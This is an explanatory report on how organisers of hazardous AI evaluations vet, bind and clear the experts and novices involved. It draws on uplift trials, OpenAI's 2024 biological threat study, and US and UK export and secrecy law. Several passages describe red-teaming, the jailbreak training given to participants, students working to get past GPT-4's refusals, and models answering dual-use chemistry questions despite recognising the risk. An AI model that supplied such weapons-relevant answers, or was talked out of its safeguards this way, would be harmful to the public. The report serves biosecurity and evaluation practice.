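# Vetting, Confidentiality and Security Clearance of Experts in Hazardous AI Evaluations

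## Who takes part in hazardous AI evaluations and what they are shown

A hazardous evaluation tests whether an AI model can help someone cause mass harm, especially with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Its tasks or answers could do damage if they spread. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and so do government institutes and independent research groups. All of them rely on people as well as software, including chemists, virologists, nuclear scientists and, in some tests, volunteers with little laboratory experience. These people read material that the organisers would not publish, so the organisers have to decide whom to admit and what participants may disclose afterwards.

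Much of the testing needs no volunteers, because a program can put thousands of exam questions to a model and count the right answers. But exam scores are weak evidence of whether a model crosses the danger thresholds companies set for themselves, which concern what a person could do with the model. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon counts its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as crossed if a model's expert-level, interactive instruction helps a non-expert materially more than public tools and research do, enough to produce and deploy such a weapon reliably. Amazon therefore paired automated question sets with uplift trials, which compare how people with and without an AI model perform on the same tasks.

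A model's test scores can differ greatly from the results of trials with people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer, some with large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) and some with only the internet. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate, but the LLMs alone often did better than the novices using them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Four of the 77 with LLMs completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet. Both trials used models from around mid-2025, which stronger ones have since replaced, but the gap between what a model knows and what a person can do with it is the reason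 to include people in evaluations.

More basically, evaluations need experts because few people can recognize a correct answer to a hard question in virology or weapons chemistry.

### The roles

The task writer composes the questions and reference answers, and so knows everything about that part of the test. A question about why a laboratory procedure fails is often harmless by itself, but an answer that explains how to fix it may be hazardous. Test makers can reduce this risk by removing sensitive information. One question set in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* was strictly filtered for such information before its public release. Secrecy also helps keep the results valid. Zhang and colleagues used eight question sets, two of them publicly available online, and found that a few participants had come across the exact questions there. They stopped collecting data early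 on one of the two public sets.

Baseline takers provide the human scores that evaluators compare with the model's. When they are specialists, their scores form an expert baseline. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except an LLM or a colleague. Novices with LLMs beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert baseline. Baseline takers need to see only the task text, not the reference answers, model outputs or results. The experts in the study also had to be new to each question, so a virologist who wrote or reviewed a question could not answer it for the baseline. Every question therefore requires at least two specialists.

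Participants in an uplift trial see the task text but not the reference answers, and those in the group with AI also see the model's output. They need not be experts. Hong and colleagues took nobody with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A trial can therefore show this material to people whom no professional body has ever trained or supervised.

How much a model tells participants depends on which version they use. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are filters that block such requests or the answers to them. They also keep a helpful-only version for testing, which answers dangerous requests instead of refusing them. This version is needed because refusals can hide what a model knows. On the longest virology task in Zhang and colleagues' study, two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and each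 refusal scored zero. The average score therefore reflected both refusals and gaps in the models' knowledge, but only the gaps would limit someone who removed or evaded the safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models with the classifiers switched off, which are not fully helpful-only because their training may still lead them to refuse.

Red teamers deliberately try to draw harmful output or behaviour from a model, mostly without a set task. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes instructions that can be entirely open-ended and model versions ranging from early snapshots with no safety measures to the finished product. OpenAI asks each tester to record the prompts and output, the type of problem, a risk rating and the reasoning behind the rating. So red teamers start with little sensitive material but may finish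 with a great deal, including a method nobody else knows for getting past the safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues list this among the dangers of red teaming and call for strict access protocols and responsible disclosure.

Graders probably see the most. They need the task, the reference answer or marking scheme, and every participant's answers, including the good ones. Grading also makes the answers more dangerous, because a novice's correct plan looks much like a plausible but useless one until a specialist identifies which is which.

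Graders do not need to know which participants had access to the AI. In the laboratory trial, two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and intermixed those of the two groups before anyone measured them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the team members who collected the data could not see the answers, except those to the two public question sets, and saw no results until collection had ended. Both measures are meant to prevent bias, but they also reduce the number of people who have all the information about a study.

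Final results reach the most people. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weighed the ethical risks of publishing the trial by Hong and colleagues, then authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a seat on the board. Zhang and colleagues published aggregate results without operational detail, arguing that early warning helps the people who must prepare defences.

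### What could leak, and what guards it

The first concern is public safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. The information need not belong to anyone. A test that gathers fifty tips for growing a virus in one file can be a hazard even if each tip is unclassified and freely available in a university library.

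Governments decide by law or regulation who may see state secrets. These secrets matter most when AI models are tested for nuclear risks, because a model's answer might contain or confirm classified information even if the person asking has no access to it. This is why scientists with clearances from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, do this testing.

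Company secrets include the unreleased model, its weaknesses and how its filters work. Ahmad and colleagues also worry that early access could give outside testers an unfair advantage over rivals, since testers often have research or business interests of their own.

The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) suggested legal advice and confidentiality agreements for market-sensitive data, and a secure environment with "appropriately cleared officials" for tests that touch national security. It also advised companies to let outside evaluators share and discuss their findings, with possible exceptions for information that is proprietary, could do substantial harm if it spread, or would distort competition. These categories overlap. For example, a newly found way around a model's safeguards endangers the public and embarrasses the company, which gives the company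 a reason unrelated to safety to keep it secret.

Organisers and governments protect what participants are shown mainly through vetting, nondisclosure agreements and security clearances. Vetting covers all the checks organisers make on a person before giving them access, from identity and references to criminal records. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids a participant to reveal specified information. A security clearance is a government's formal decision, after an investigation, that a person may see classified information up to a given level.

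Vetting, confidentiality and security clearance don't always come together, though people often speak as if they did. For example, a university might check a virologist's identity, references and criminal record before letting her work with a dangerous virus. She could then publish what she finds without ever signing a confidentiality agreement or holding a clearance.

Suppose an AI company finds Ingrid Maas's name in a conference programme and emails her a contract. She signs it the same afternoon and receives a login for an unreleased model. She is under an NDA, but nobody has checked anything about her, including whether she was the person who signed.

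An expert who once worked in a defence laboratory might still hold a clearance and agree to grade virology answers for a small research charity that runs no checks and offers no contract. The government that cleared her investigated her, and in the United States it would also have had her sign a secrecy agreement. That agreement concerns classified information, so it would not stop her from describing the charity's unclassified questions to a colleague. The charity cannot read her file, and knows only that a government once found her trustworthy for that government's purposes.

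### More people, more exposure

Every added participant improves the measurement but is also one more person who has seen the material. Evaluators can reduce this conflict but not eliminate it.

The laboratory trial shows why evaluations may need more participants. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, for which about 75 people per group would have been enough. The tasks proved much harder, and so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Raising that chance to 80% would take a little over 300 people per group, about four times as many as took part, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions (a one-sided test at the 5% level).

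Adding participants makes an evaluation's averages more precise but raises the chance of a leak. The margin of error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many. Suppose each participant independently has a probability *p* of passing on sensitive material. The probability that at least one of *n* participants does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *np* when *np* is small, so halving the margin of error nearly quadruples the risk of a leak. If *p* were one in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of a leak would be 1% with ten participants and 14% with 150.

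Vetting and NDAs are meant to make leaks less likely. Organisers can also limit what a single leak would reveal by showing each person less. The study by Zhang and colleagues included groups at both extremes. Ten people without science backgrounds worked through its six written question sets, 206 questions in all, over two months. Another 47, with scientific and programming backgrounds, typically did one coding task each. Using a small group meant that fewer people saw the questions, but each member saw many of them, and the result depends on the habits of ten people. In the larger group, a careless participant could typically have revealed only one task.

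Another option is to change the task. Hong and colleagues had participants practise the steps of making a virus on a stand-in of the kind that laboratories use to carry genes, and none of the five tasks required a dangerous pathogen. That let them recruit through advertisements at universities and on social media around Boston, which would not work for nuclear weapons designers. Competent graders may also be getting scarcer because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, the people who judge models' output need to know more as models reason better in difficult fields.

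### From 2022 to 2026

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before it published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Their fields included chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, law and education. OpenAI chose them for their research or experience and gave them early versions of the model. It acknowledged that its selection favoured highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries. The work was exploratory and had no control group, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* presents it as a way to find problems, not as a full assessment of the risks.

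On 24 October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had started that July, issued a paper on what red teaming means, according to the list in its *Publications*. The British guidance appeared the same month, ahead of the AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November.

Controlled comparisons came next, including OpenAI's 2024 biological threat study. Early uplift trials had only eight to ten participants, according to Zhang and colleagues. Even so, trials that Anthropic ran with novices contributed to its decision in May 2025 to place Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety rules. Meanwhile, the industry was trying to standardise the work. The Frontier Model Forum published a classification of biological safety evaluations in December 2024 and proposed tiers for reporting them in March 2025.

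The laboratory trial with 153 people ran from June to August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, the same month as those of Zhang and colleagues. By then governments were also running tests, through the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, and NNSA scientists working on nuclear questions. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum turned to CBRN evaluations in several languages, for which a human grader would need to know the science and read the language.

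## The precautions in OpenAI's 2024 biological threat study

On 31 January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which reports a controlled uplift trial of GPT-4 on biological threats. OpenAI ran the trial with Gryphon Scientific, a US biosecurity consultancy, and said it was the largest of its kind that it knew of. An appendix explains how the organisers screened, trained and supervised the participants. The paper describes most of the precautions, from recruitment to publication, and shows how they affected the measurement.

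### Design and results

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 gave people better access to information about biological threats than the internet did. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, used only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4.

Gryphon's specialists wrote five research tasks, one for each of five stages in creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Every participant was asked to do all five in random order. A Gryphon expert with a PhD in virology and over a decade of experience in threat assessment scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. A second outside expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. The human graders did not know which answers came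 from people with GPT-4.

Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, though OpenAI thought this might be partly because language models write long answers. People with GPT-4 were no faster and found the tasks no easier.

None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. It used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each test in a study with ten would have to meet a 0.5% threshold. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the accuracy result would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also argues that the usual standard is poorly suited to this work because it is designed to prevent false alarms, and overlooking a real danger could do much more harm.

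The mild effect that OpenAI found in 2024 is no reassurance about current models. The standard model in the trial was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and in June 2026 Anthropic judged that its own Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But anyone planning a trial today still faces the same decisions about participants that OpenAI did.

### Who could take part

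Students and biologists had to meet the same five conditions. One was being a US person, which OpenAI defines as a citizen or permanent resident. OpenAI gives no reason for this rule, but export law may be part of it, since the United States can treat showing controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export, and permanent residents are exempt. The rule excluded researchers on temporary visas, who are common in American laboratories.

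Participants also had to pass a criminal background check, which can reveal only what police and courts have recorded.

The third condition was training, which Gryphon delivered in three parts. One part covered dual-use research, whose results could serve good or harmful ends. The trainers explained the seven experimental effects, such as making a pathogen more harmful, that brought research under the US oversight policy of the time. They gave examples from drug development, media and communication research, and language models, and compared the benefits of each with its potential for misuse.

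Participants were told in confidentiality training that what they produced could help an attacker even if all of it came from open sources. They were not to discuss the content of the evaluation, post anything about it online, save what they had generated, or use phones and other restricted devices. The warning about open sources was probably the one they most needed, because a biologist might otherwise assume that published protocols are no secret and tell a colleague which ones she had looked for.

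OpenAI wrote the training on language models, which covered how to prompt them, how they go wrong, and common jailbreaks (ways to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse). Participants could practise and ask staff questions. OpenAI took care to limit the spread of hazardous knowledge in the study, but this training taught a hundred people something about evading safeguards. Jailbreaks were useful to the students with GPT-4 because their version still refused dangerous requests.

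Fourth, everyone signed an NDA. It presumably gave legal force to what the confidentiality training asked for, but OpenAI did not publish its terms.

The last condition was that participants give informed consent through Gryphon's institutional review board, an ethics committee that reviews research on people. Such a board mainly protects participants, who in this study agreed to a criminal background check, close supervision and exposure to knowledge they might rather not have. Its approval does not show that anyone has weighed the danger to the public.

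### Inside the sessions

All participants worked in live, proctored sessions of at most five hours. OpenAI added security for the biologists because some of them were using a more dangerous model. The biologists worked at a secure site, where staff confiscated their phones and a proctor watched their screens. OpenAI does not say where the students worked or how their proctors supervised them.

Taking participants' phones and monitoring their screens protects the results as well as hazardous information. A participant could use a phone to photograph hazardous text, and someone in the internet-only group could also use one to reach a chatbot. OpenAI had told that group that using any generative AI, including the AI features of search engines, would disqualify them. If some of them had cheated undetected, the gap between the groups would probably have narrowed and GPT-4 would have looked less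 dangerous than it was. The students were probably more tempted than the biologists, because about half of the students used language models every day and very few of the biologists did.

The more dangerous model was a helpful-only version of GPT-4, which OpenAI calls "research-only". Only the biologists in the GPT-4 group received it. OpenAI ran the models on firewalled servers in a restricted part of its systems. Participants reached them through an encrypted connection that worked only during the experiment, so copied login details would have been useless afterwards. OpenAI also restricted access to the helpful-only model within the company, a precaution that vetting outside participants could not replace.

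Gryphon gave each of the five tasks a different biological agent and a different process, so a participant who remembered every answer could not have combined them into instructions for any one weapon. Pooling notes would not have helped, since all participants had the same tasks.

This arrangement limited what participants could learn from the tasks, but a biologist with the helpful-only version could still have asked the model about the stages that Gryphon had left out for a given agent. The proctor might have noticed, and OpenAI saved the conversations, so it could have found out later. Without this supervision, dividing up the tasks would have given much weaker protection.

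OpenAI also recorded which websites participants used. When it published the results, it withheld the task list and scoring rubric, except for one example task with a few marking criteria, and redacted parts of the model response it included.

### What the controls cost

OpenAI attributes the five-hour limit to security and acknowledges that a malicious person would face no such limit. Only two of the 100 participants ran out of time, and the median time was about three hours, so few people needed longer for the answers they chose to give, but this doesn't show what they would have achieved in two weeks. The limit could bias the result in either direction, because more time would help people with GPT-4 pursue its suggestions but would also help the others catch up. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, had concluded from a study of teams that language models did not increase access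 to information about biological threats. OpenAI lists its much shorter sessions among several possible reasons why the two studies' findings differed.

For security reasons, OpenAI also disabled GPT-4's tools for browsing the web and analysing data. Losing browsing may not have mattered much, since participants could search the web themselves, but OpenAI accepts that tools could have made the model noticeably more useful.

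Giving the helpful-only model only to biologists probably weakened the measurement most. Danger thresholds such as Amazon's concern what a model enables a non-expert to do, but no group of students in the trial used a GPT-4 that would answer everything. The students used the standard model and spent a fair amount of time trying to get past its safeguards. A rough text search found refusals in about 10% of their conversations, against about 1% of the biologists', with a few technical errors in both counts. The students' gain of 0.25 points therefore reflects the safeguards as well as GPT-4's capabilities. The trial also can't show whether the biologists gained more because of their training or because they had a different model.

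OpenAI says it gave the model that never refused only to the biologists, its "vetted expert cohort", because the model was sensitive. It also had a scientific reason, which was that the biologists had less practice with chatbots and this model spared them from having to learn jailbreaks. The students had passed the same criminal check and signed an NDA, which suggests that OpenAI did not think those conditions were enough for access to the model.

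Dividing the tasks among different biological agents has a drawback that OpenAI does not discuss. In a real project, a mistake at one stage would spoil the next, but participants in the trial started afresh with each task. Five scores on unrelated problems can't show whether a person could complete a whole project.

Anthropic later made different choices on several of these points. It gave participants in its own trials up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and the assisted group used a version of Claude without safeguards, which Anthropic described as access for "trusted parties" in limited cases. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' practices, each group had 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic hired through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor. The task was closer to what an attacker would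 attempt, but the groups were less than half the size of OpenAI's.

OpenAI also tried to keep its sample as small as it could without spoiling the study, citing cost and time as well as information hazards. With 25 people in each of the four groups, it could detect only very large effects. OpenAI wanted an evaluation that it could repeat, and each repetition would expose a new group of people to information about biological threats. If ten developers each ran a trial of this size twice a year, 2,000 people a year would see such material. Using the same people again would keep the total down, but they would come to the second trial with practice from the first.

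OpenAI does not say what the study cost, but it names payments to participants, software and security as the main expenses. It says it looked for savings but found few, because it regarded the security measures as non-negotiable and needed many people for several hours each.

### What OpenAI left out

Another team could copy much of the session procedure from what OpenAI published, but not the vetting. OpenAI does not say whether it ran the criminal checks itself or left them to Gryphon or a contractor, which records the checks covered, or how far back they went. It also doesn't say what would have disqualified someone, so a reader can't tell whether an old conviction for shoplifting or a recent one for threatening a colleague would have kept a person out of the study.

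OpenAI did not report how many people failed the checks or withdrew when they learned of the conditions. Those numbers would help readers judge the results, because screening can change who ends up in a sample. OpenAI found that its student group was more educated and experienced than expected, with a median age of 25, and attributed this to how it recruited participants, but without the numbers readers can't tell whether the checks also contributed.

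OpenAI also doesn't say how long the NDA lasts, whether participants signed it with OpenAI, Gryphon or both, or whether it lets them report concerns about the study to a regulator. A permanent duty of silence would be a heavier burden on a 25-year-old student than one that ends after two years.

A hundred participants did five tasks each and produced nearly 500 answers, and the experts' scores show which were good. OpenAI told participants to save nothing, but it had to keep the answers long enough to grade them, and it saved the conversations with GPT-4 for analysis. It does not say who can read this material now or when it will be deleted. The collection is probably more sensitive than anything a single participant could remember.

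Some of these omissions may be deliberate. A list of disqualifying offences would show an unsuitable applicant what to hide, and details of where the answers are kept could help a thief. But publishing the number of people rejected or the length of the NDA seems unlikely to cause harm.

### The controls in a laboratory trial of 2025

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues also took place onsite, and its organisers describe their session controls in similar detail.

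| | OpenAI, 2024 | Hong and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to five hours | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Phones | Staff confiscated the biologists' phones | The study supplied phones |
| Outside contact | A proctor watched the biologists' screens | Firewalls blocked email, messaging and chatrooms; participants could read forums but not post |
| AI in the internet-only group | Forbidden, with disqualification for breaches | Forbidden, and blocked on the devices and the network |
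| Model in the AI group | Helpful-only GPT-4 for biologists, standard GPT-4 for students, no tools | Several companies' models, without safety classifiers |
| Records | Websites used, conversations with the model | Searches, conversations with the models, screen time |
| Tasks | Five stages, each with a different agent | Five laboratory exercises with unconnected, low-risk materials |

Hong and colleagues used their controls mostly to protect the comparison between the groups. They were testing whether a novice could learn without outside help, so emailing a friend with a biology degree for help would have spoiled the result. They had much less to keep secret because their materials were harmless, though like Gryphon they kept the tasks unconnected. Their published eligibility rules cover age, English, availability and laboratory experience, but not nationality or criminal record.

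Their participants had up to 156 hours in the laboratory, about thirty times as long as OpenAI allowed, and went home after each session. Over eight weeks, confiscating phones at the door would have protected little, because people could have described their day to anyone that evening. It would also have made it harder to upload images for the models to analyse, which 60% of those with AI did, presumably often with photographs of their own work. Supplying phones with blocked applications kept that possible.

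The firewalls worked only inside the laboratory, so elsewhere the organisers had to rely on rules. They forbade everyone to study the tasks at home and the internet-only group to use language models for help. In the exit survey, four of the 76 people in that group admitted to occasionally using AI tools. Excluding them did not change the conclusions, though others may have done the same without admitting it. OpenAI's participants had only one short period in which they could cheat, and a proctor watched the biologists throughout it.

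The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues had looser controls than either. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest task. They agreed not to share the questions, and the researchers gave each question set a code name to discourage cheating. The researchers logged AI model use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They acknowledge that the study "relied on the honest effort of the participants", but argue that most of those doing the written tasks were in-person staff on hourly pay, who had little reason to cheat.

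That argument applies better to cheating than to leaks. Zhang and colleagues' participants opened each task as a PDF, took notes in an online document and uploaded a copy at the end, so written traces of the questions could remain in several places afterwards. OpenAI had told its participants to save nothing. An organiser who wants to give people as long as Zhang and colleagues did, but with questions as sensitive as OpenAI's, would need another way for them to keep notes from one day to the next, such as on a machine that stays at the site.

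## Deciding how sensitive a task is and whether a safer one would do

An organiser should decide how sensitive the tasks are before recruiting anyone, because that largely determines who may take part and under what conditions. OpenAI needed a secure site because its tasks and its helpful-only model could reveal a lot of sensitive information. Hong and colleagues could let participants go home every evening, since their materials revealed very little.

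For each task, the organiser has to judge separately what the text would reveal and what the best answer would reveal. The best answer may go beyond the reference answer in the marking scheme, since a strong model can produce something the task writer did not know. Any sorting by sensitivity is therefore provisional until someone has read the first outputs. The person sorting the tasks must know the field well enough to recognise a dangerous answer. Task writers do, but they have a reason to rate their own questions as usable, so it is useful to have a second specialist check their ratings.

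| What the text or best answer contains | Main US rule | Who may see it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Public knowledge | None | Anyone |
| Public facts assembled into something more useful | No general rule | Whoever the organiser admits |
| Controlled technical data | Export regulations | Citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum; others may need a licence |
| Results of high-risk biology | Policy of 20 July 2026, on funding and laboratory work | No general rule on readers |
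| Classified information | Executive Order 13526 of 2009 | People with a clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know |
| Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | People cleared for this category who need it for their work |

A task can belong to several categories at once, in which case the organiser has to satisfy all the rules that apply.

### Public facts, alone and assembled

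Most of what an evaluation asks about is in textbooks and journals that anyone may read, but information isn't legally public just because it is online. Under Executive Order 13526, which governs most US classification, a leak does not declassify a document, so a task writer who copies a figure from a leaked report puts classified information in the test.

Assembled facts are harder to deal with because the hazard comes from how they are selected and ordered, which US law barely addresses. A federal statute on explosives and weapons of mass destruction makes it a crime to distribute instructions for making them, but only if the distributor intends a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient does. An honest evaluation meets neither condition. The classification order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items that together reveal something the separate items do not,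 but only if the government owns, produced or controls the information. For a private company's question set, the organiser's own vetting and contracts are usually the only protection.

The UK is stricter. Section 58 of its Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, whatever the collector's purpose, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Parliament added academic research to the statute as an example of a reasonable excuse in 2019. A British organiser would do well to record why each file exists and who authorised it, and to ask a lawyer whether a company's testing counts as research. EU law is closer to the American approach. A 2017 directive requires member states to punish people who give instruction in weapons or hazardous substances knowing that the recipient means to use it for terrorism.

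### Export controls and foreign nationals

Two sets of US regulations control technical information that could help someone make weapons. The State Department's rules cover military items, including chemical and biological agents adapted for war, and the Commerce Department's rules cover civilian items with military uses. Under both, releasing controlled information to a foreign person inside the United States, even in conversation or by showing them a screen, counts as an export (a "deemed export"). Citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum are not foreign persons under these rules, but someone on a student or work visa is.

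The two departments also differ on which country receives the export. A chemist in Boston on a work visa might have been born an Iranian citizen and later become a Canadian one. The Commerce Department looks at her most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats the export as going to Canada. The State Department counts every country where she has held citizenship, so it treats the export as going to Iran too, and a licence for Iran is very unlikely. An organiser who asks only for a current passport would miss her Iranian citizenship.

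Published information is exempt, and so are the results of basic research that the researchers are free to publish. The second exemption can be lost if a university team signs a contract forbidding publication, even for good safety reasons. The team's foreign students may then need licences for work they could otherwise have joined without one. This matters only if the information is on a control list, but troubleshooting advice for a listed agent might be. The rules are less clear when a model supplies the information. Because the organiser chose the model and gave the participant a login, it is more cautious to treat the output as released by the organiser.

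British and EU export rules mostly concern information that crosses a border. A London organiser needs a licence to email controlled technology to a grader in Toronto, but ordinarily doesn't need one to show it to a Canadian colleague in London, unless the organiser knows, or the government has warned, that it may be used in a weapons programme abroad. The UK separately screens many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects before they begin work, through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme. The EU's 2021 regulation also covers technical assistance linked to such weapons when it is given inside the EU to a visitor who lives outside it. The American test depends on nationality and immigration status rather than residence.

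### Dual-use biology in 2026

OpenAI's 2024 training for participants explained an American policy on dual-use research that no longer applies. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal funding for work with a biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and the consequences for society could be serious. Where those outcomes are only possible, an independent body must first review the proposal. Mondaq's legal summary, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), notes that the older rules relied mainly on lists of named pathogens, while the new ones can apply to any biological agent. An organiser can therefore no longer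 clear a laboratory task simply by checking that its organism is not on a list.

The policy concerns experiments and funding, and it sets no general rule about who may read a question. A written test involves no biological agent, and the policy does not regulate purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government lists as of concern. A laboratory uplift trial could fall under the policy if its tasks changed an organism in one of the seven ways. Institutions that receive no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, but a university that receives it must report potentially dangerous work even when a private company pays for the project.

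The government issued the policy with some details still open and gave agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to write their own guidance. Mondaq reports 120 days for this guidance, but that is the policy's deadline for the lists of foreign entities of concern. Export rules and the separate regulations on holding dangerous pathogens still apply.

The UK regulates possession too. Its Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 requires laboratories to tell the government about certain pathogens and toxins they keep, and lets ministers order laboratories to deny a particular person access to them. These possession rules don't help much with hazardous text.

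### Classified information and Restricted Data

Under ordinary classification in the United States, information becomes classified when an official with the authority to classify, or someone applying such an official's earlier decision, determines that disclosure could damage national security. The government must also own, have produced or control the information. A company's own chemistry question is therefore not normally classified. The question becomes a problem if its writer draws on classified knowledge from an earlier job, perhaps without remembering where he learned it. Asking task writers about past government work is a sensible precaution, though they should say only whether that work might overlap with the task.

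British officials also use a formal classification system, backed by the Official Secrets Act 1989 and the National Security Act 2023. EU member states have their own secrecy laws, and the EU institutions have separate rules for their documents. A security clearance from one country does not automatically give someone access to another country's secrets.

Nuclear weapons are different because US law makes some information secret without anyone having to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The definition does not depend on who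 produced the data, so on this reading a physicist who works out a weapon design at home has created Restricted Data, even if she has never worked for the government.

The courts have hardly tested this doctrine. In 1979 the government obtained an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, which was based on unclassified sources and interviews. It dropped the case that September after a newspaper published similar material, so no appeals court ruled on whether the doctrine violates freedom of speech. The Act's main criminal penalties for disclosure apply only to people who intend to harm the United States or help another country, or who have reason to believe that the data will be used that way. A careless evaluator would therefore probably not go to prison, but could still have Restricted Data on an office laptop.

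On the same reading, a model's correct answer about weapon design could be Restricted Data as soon as it appears on the screen. An uncleared organiser can't check, because only someone who already knows the secret can confirm that the answer is correct. She also can't make the question safe by deleting the sensitive parts, because she doesn't know which parts they are. Anyone without government support should therefore avoid questions about weapon design.

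Britain has no exact equivalent of the American category that covers ideas from the moment anyone has them, although the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement lets the two governments exchange some nuclear weapons information. The British act of 2001 punishes disclosures that might endanger the security of nuclear sites or material, if the person intends that or is reckless about it. Whether the act covers a disclosure depends on its likely effect, whereas the American definition depends on the subject.

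### Making a task less sensitive

An organiser can often ask for something less dangerous, most simply by removing details. WMDP-Chem is a public set of 408 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that leads up to or is closely related to chemical weapons, and its makers left out what they considered too sensitive to release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores between 58.6% and 78.2% for the models tested, against 25% for guessing, and acknowledges that the benchmark does not measure whether a model would help someone in conversation. Removing details also tends to make a task easier, because the detail that makes a step hard is often the one that makes it dangerous.

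Splitting the work among participants or among unrelated tasks, as Gryphon did for OpenAI, reduces what any one person learns. It doesn't make the individual pieces less sensitive, and the organiser still has the full set. Splitting works best when the pieces are public facts that become dangerous when combined.

A third method is to ask questions whose purpose is ambiguous. Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 questions on topics including molecular design and synthesis, in October 2026. Earlier chemistry benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests, but a DualChem question might ask about a process that could make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale developed the benchmark with the US Commerce Department's testing centre, by then renamed CAISSI, which chose chemistry as the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI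 partnership* (2026), experts selected the questions and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them.

Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered around 50% of the questions correctly, with the best at roughly 67%. These are the company's own figures, and without the question format or an expert baseline it is hard to know how good 50% is. More informatively, models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's risks were, and usually answered even when they had recognised that a question was dual-use. Scale had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants similarly reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

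Ambiguous wording makes a question easier to show to people, but the answer may be just as useful to a poisoner as the answer to a blunt request. Scale has kept the questions private. Its policy head said this was to keep the test valid, because models learn the answers to widely circulated tests. Organisers may therefore have to keep even a harmless test private if they want it to stay useful.

### Proxy tasks in the laboratory

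A proxy task replaces the dangerous procedure with a harmless one that requires the same skills. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024), a US nuclear weapons laboratory that also does biology, announced that it would use "proxy tasks and materials" in a study with OpenAI. The laboratory planned to test how well experts performed and troubleshot a safe laboratory protocol with GPT-4o, which could take in images and speech.

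The pilot it eventually reported, in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), was different and recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. In early sessions, video and speech had distracted volunteers, and the model had often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to o1, a text-based reasoning model. They randomly assigned five people to use o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet without AI.

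Over about three days, each participant had to put a supplied piece of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and get them to make proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Each day's work depended on the last. Participants worked separately under observation, and a specialist helped anyone who got stuck. Three of the five with o1 completed all the steps on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After those who had failed tried again, the totals were four and three. Chemical analysis confirmed proinsulin in samples from three people with o1 and two without.

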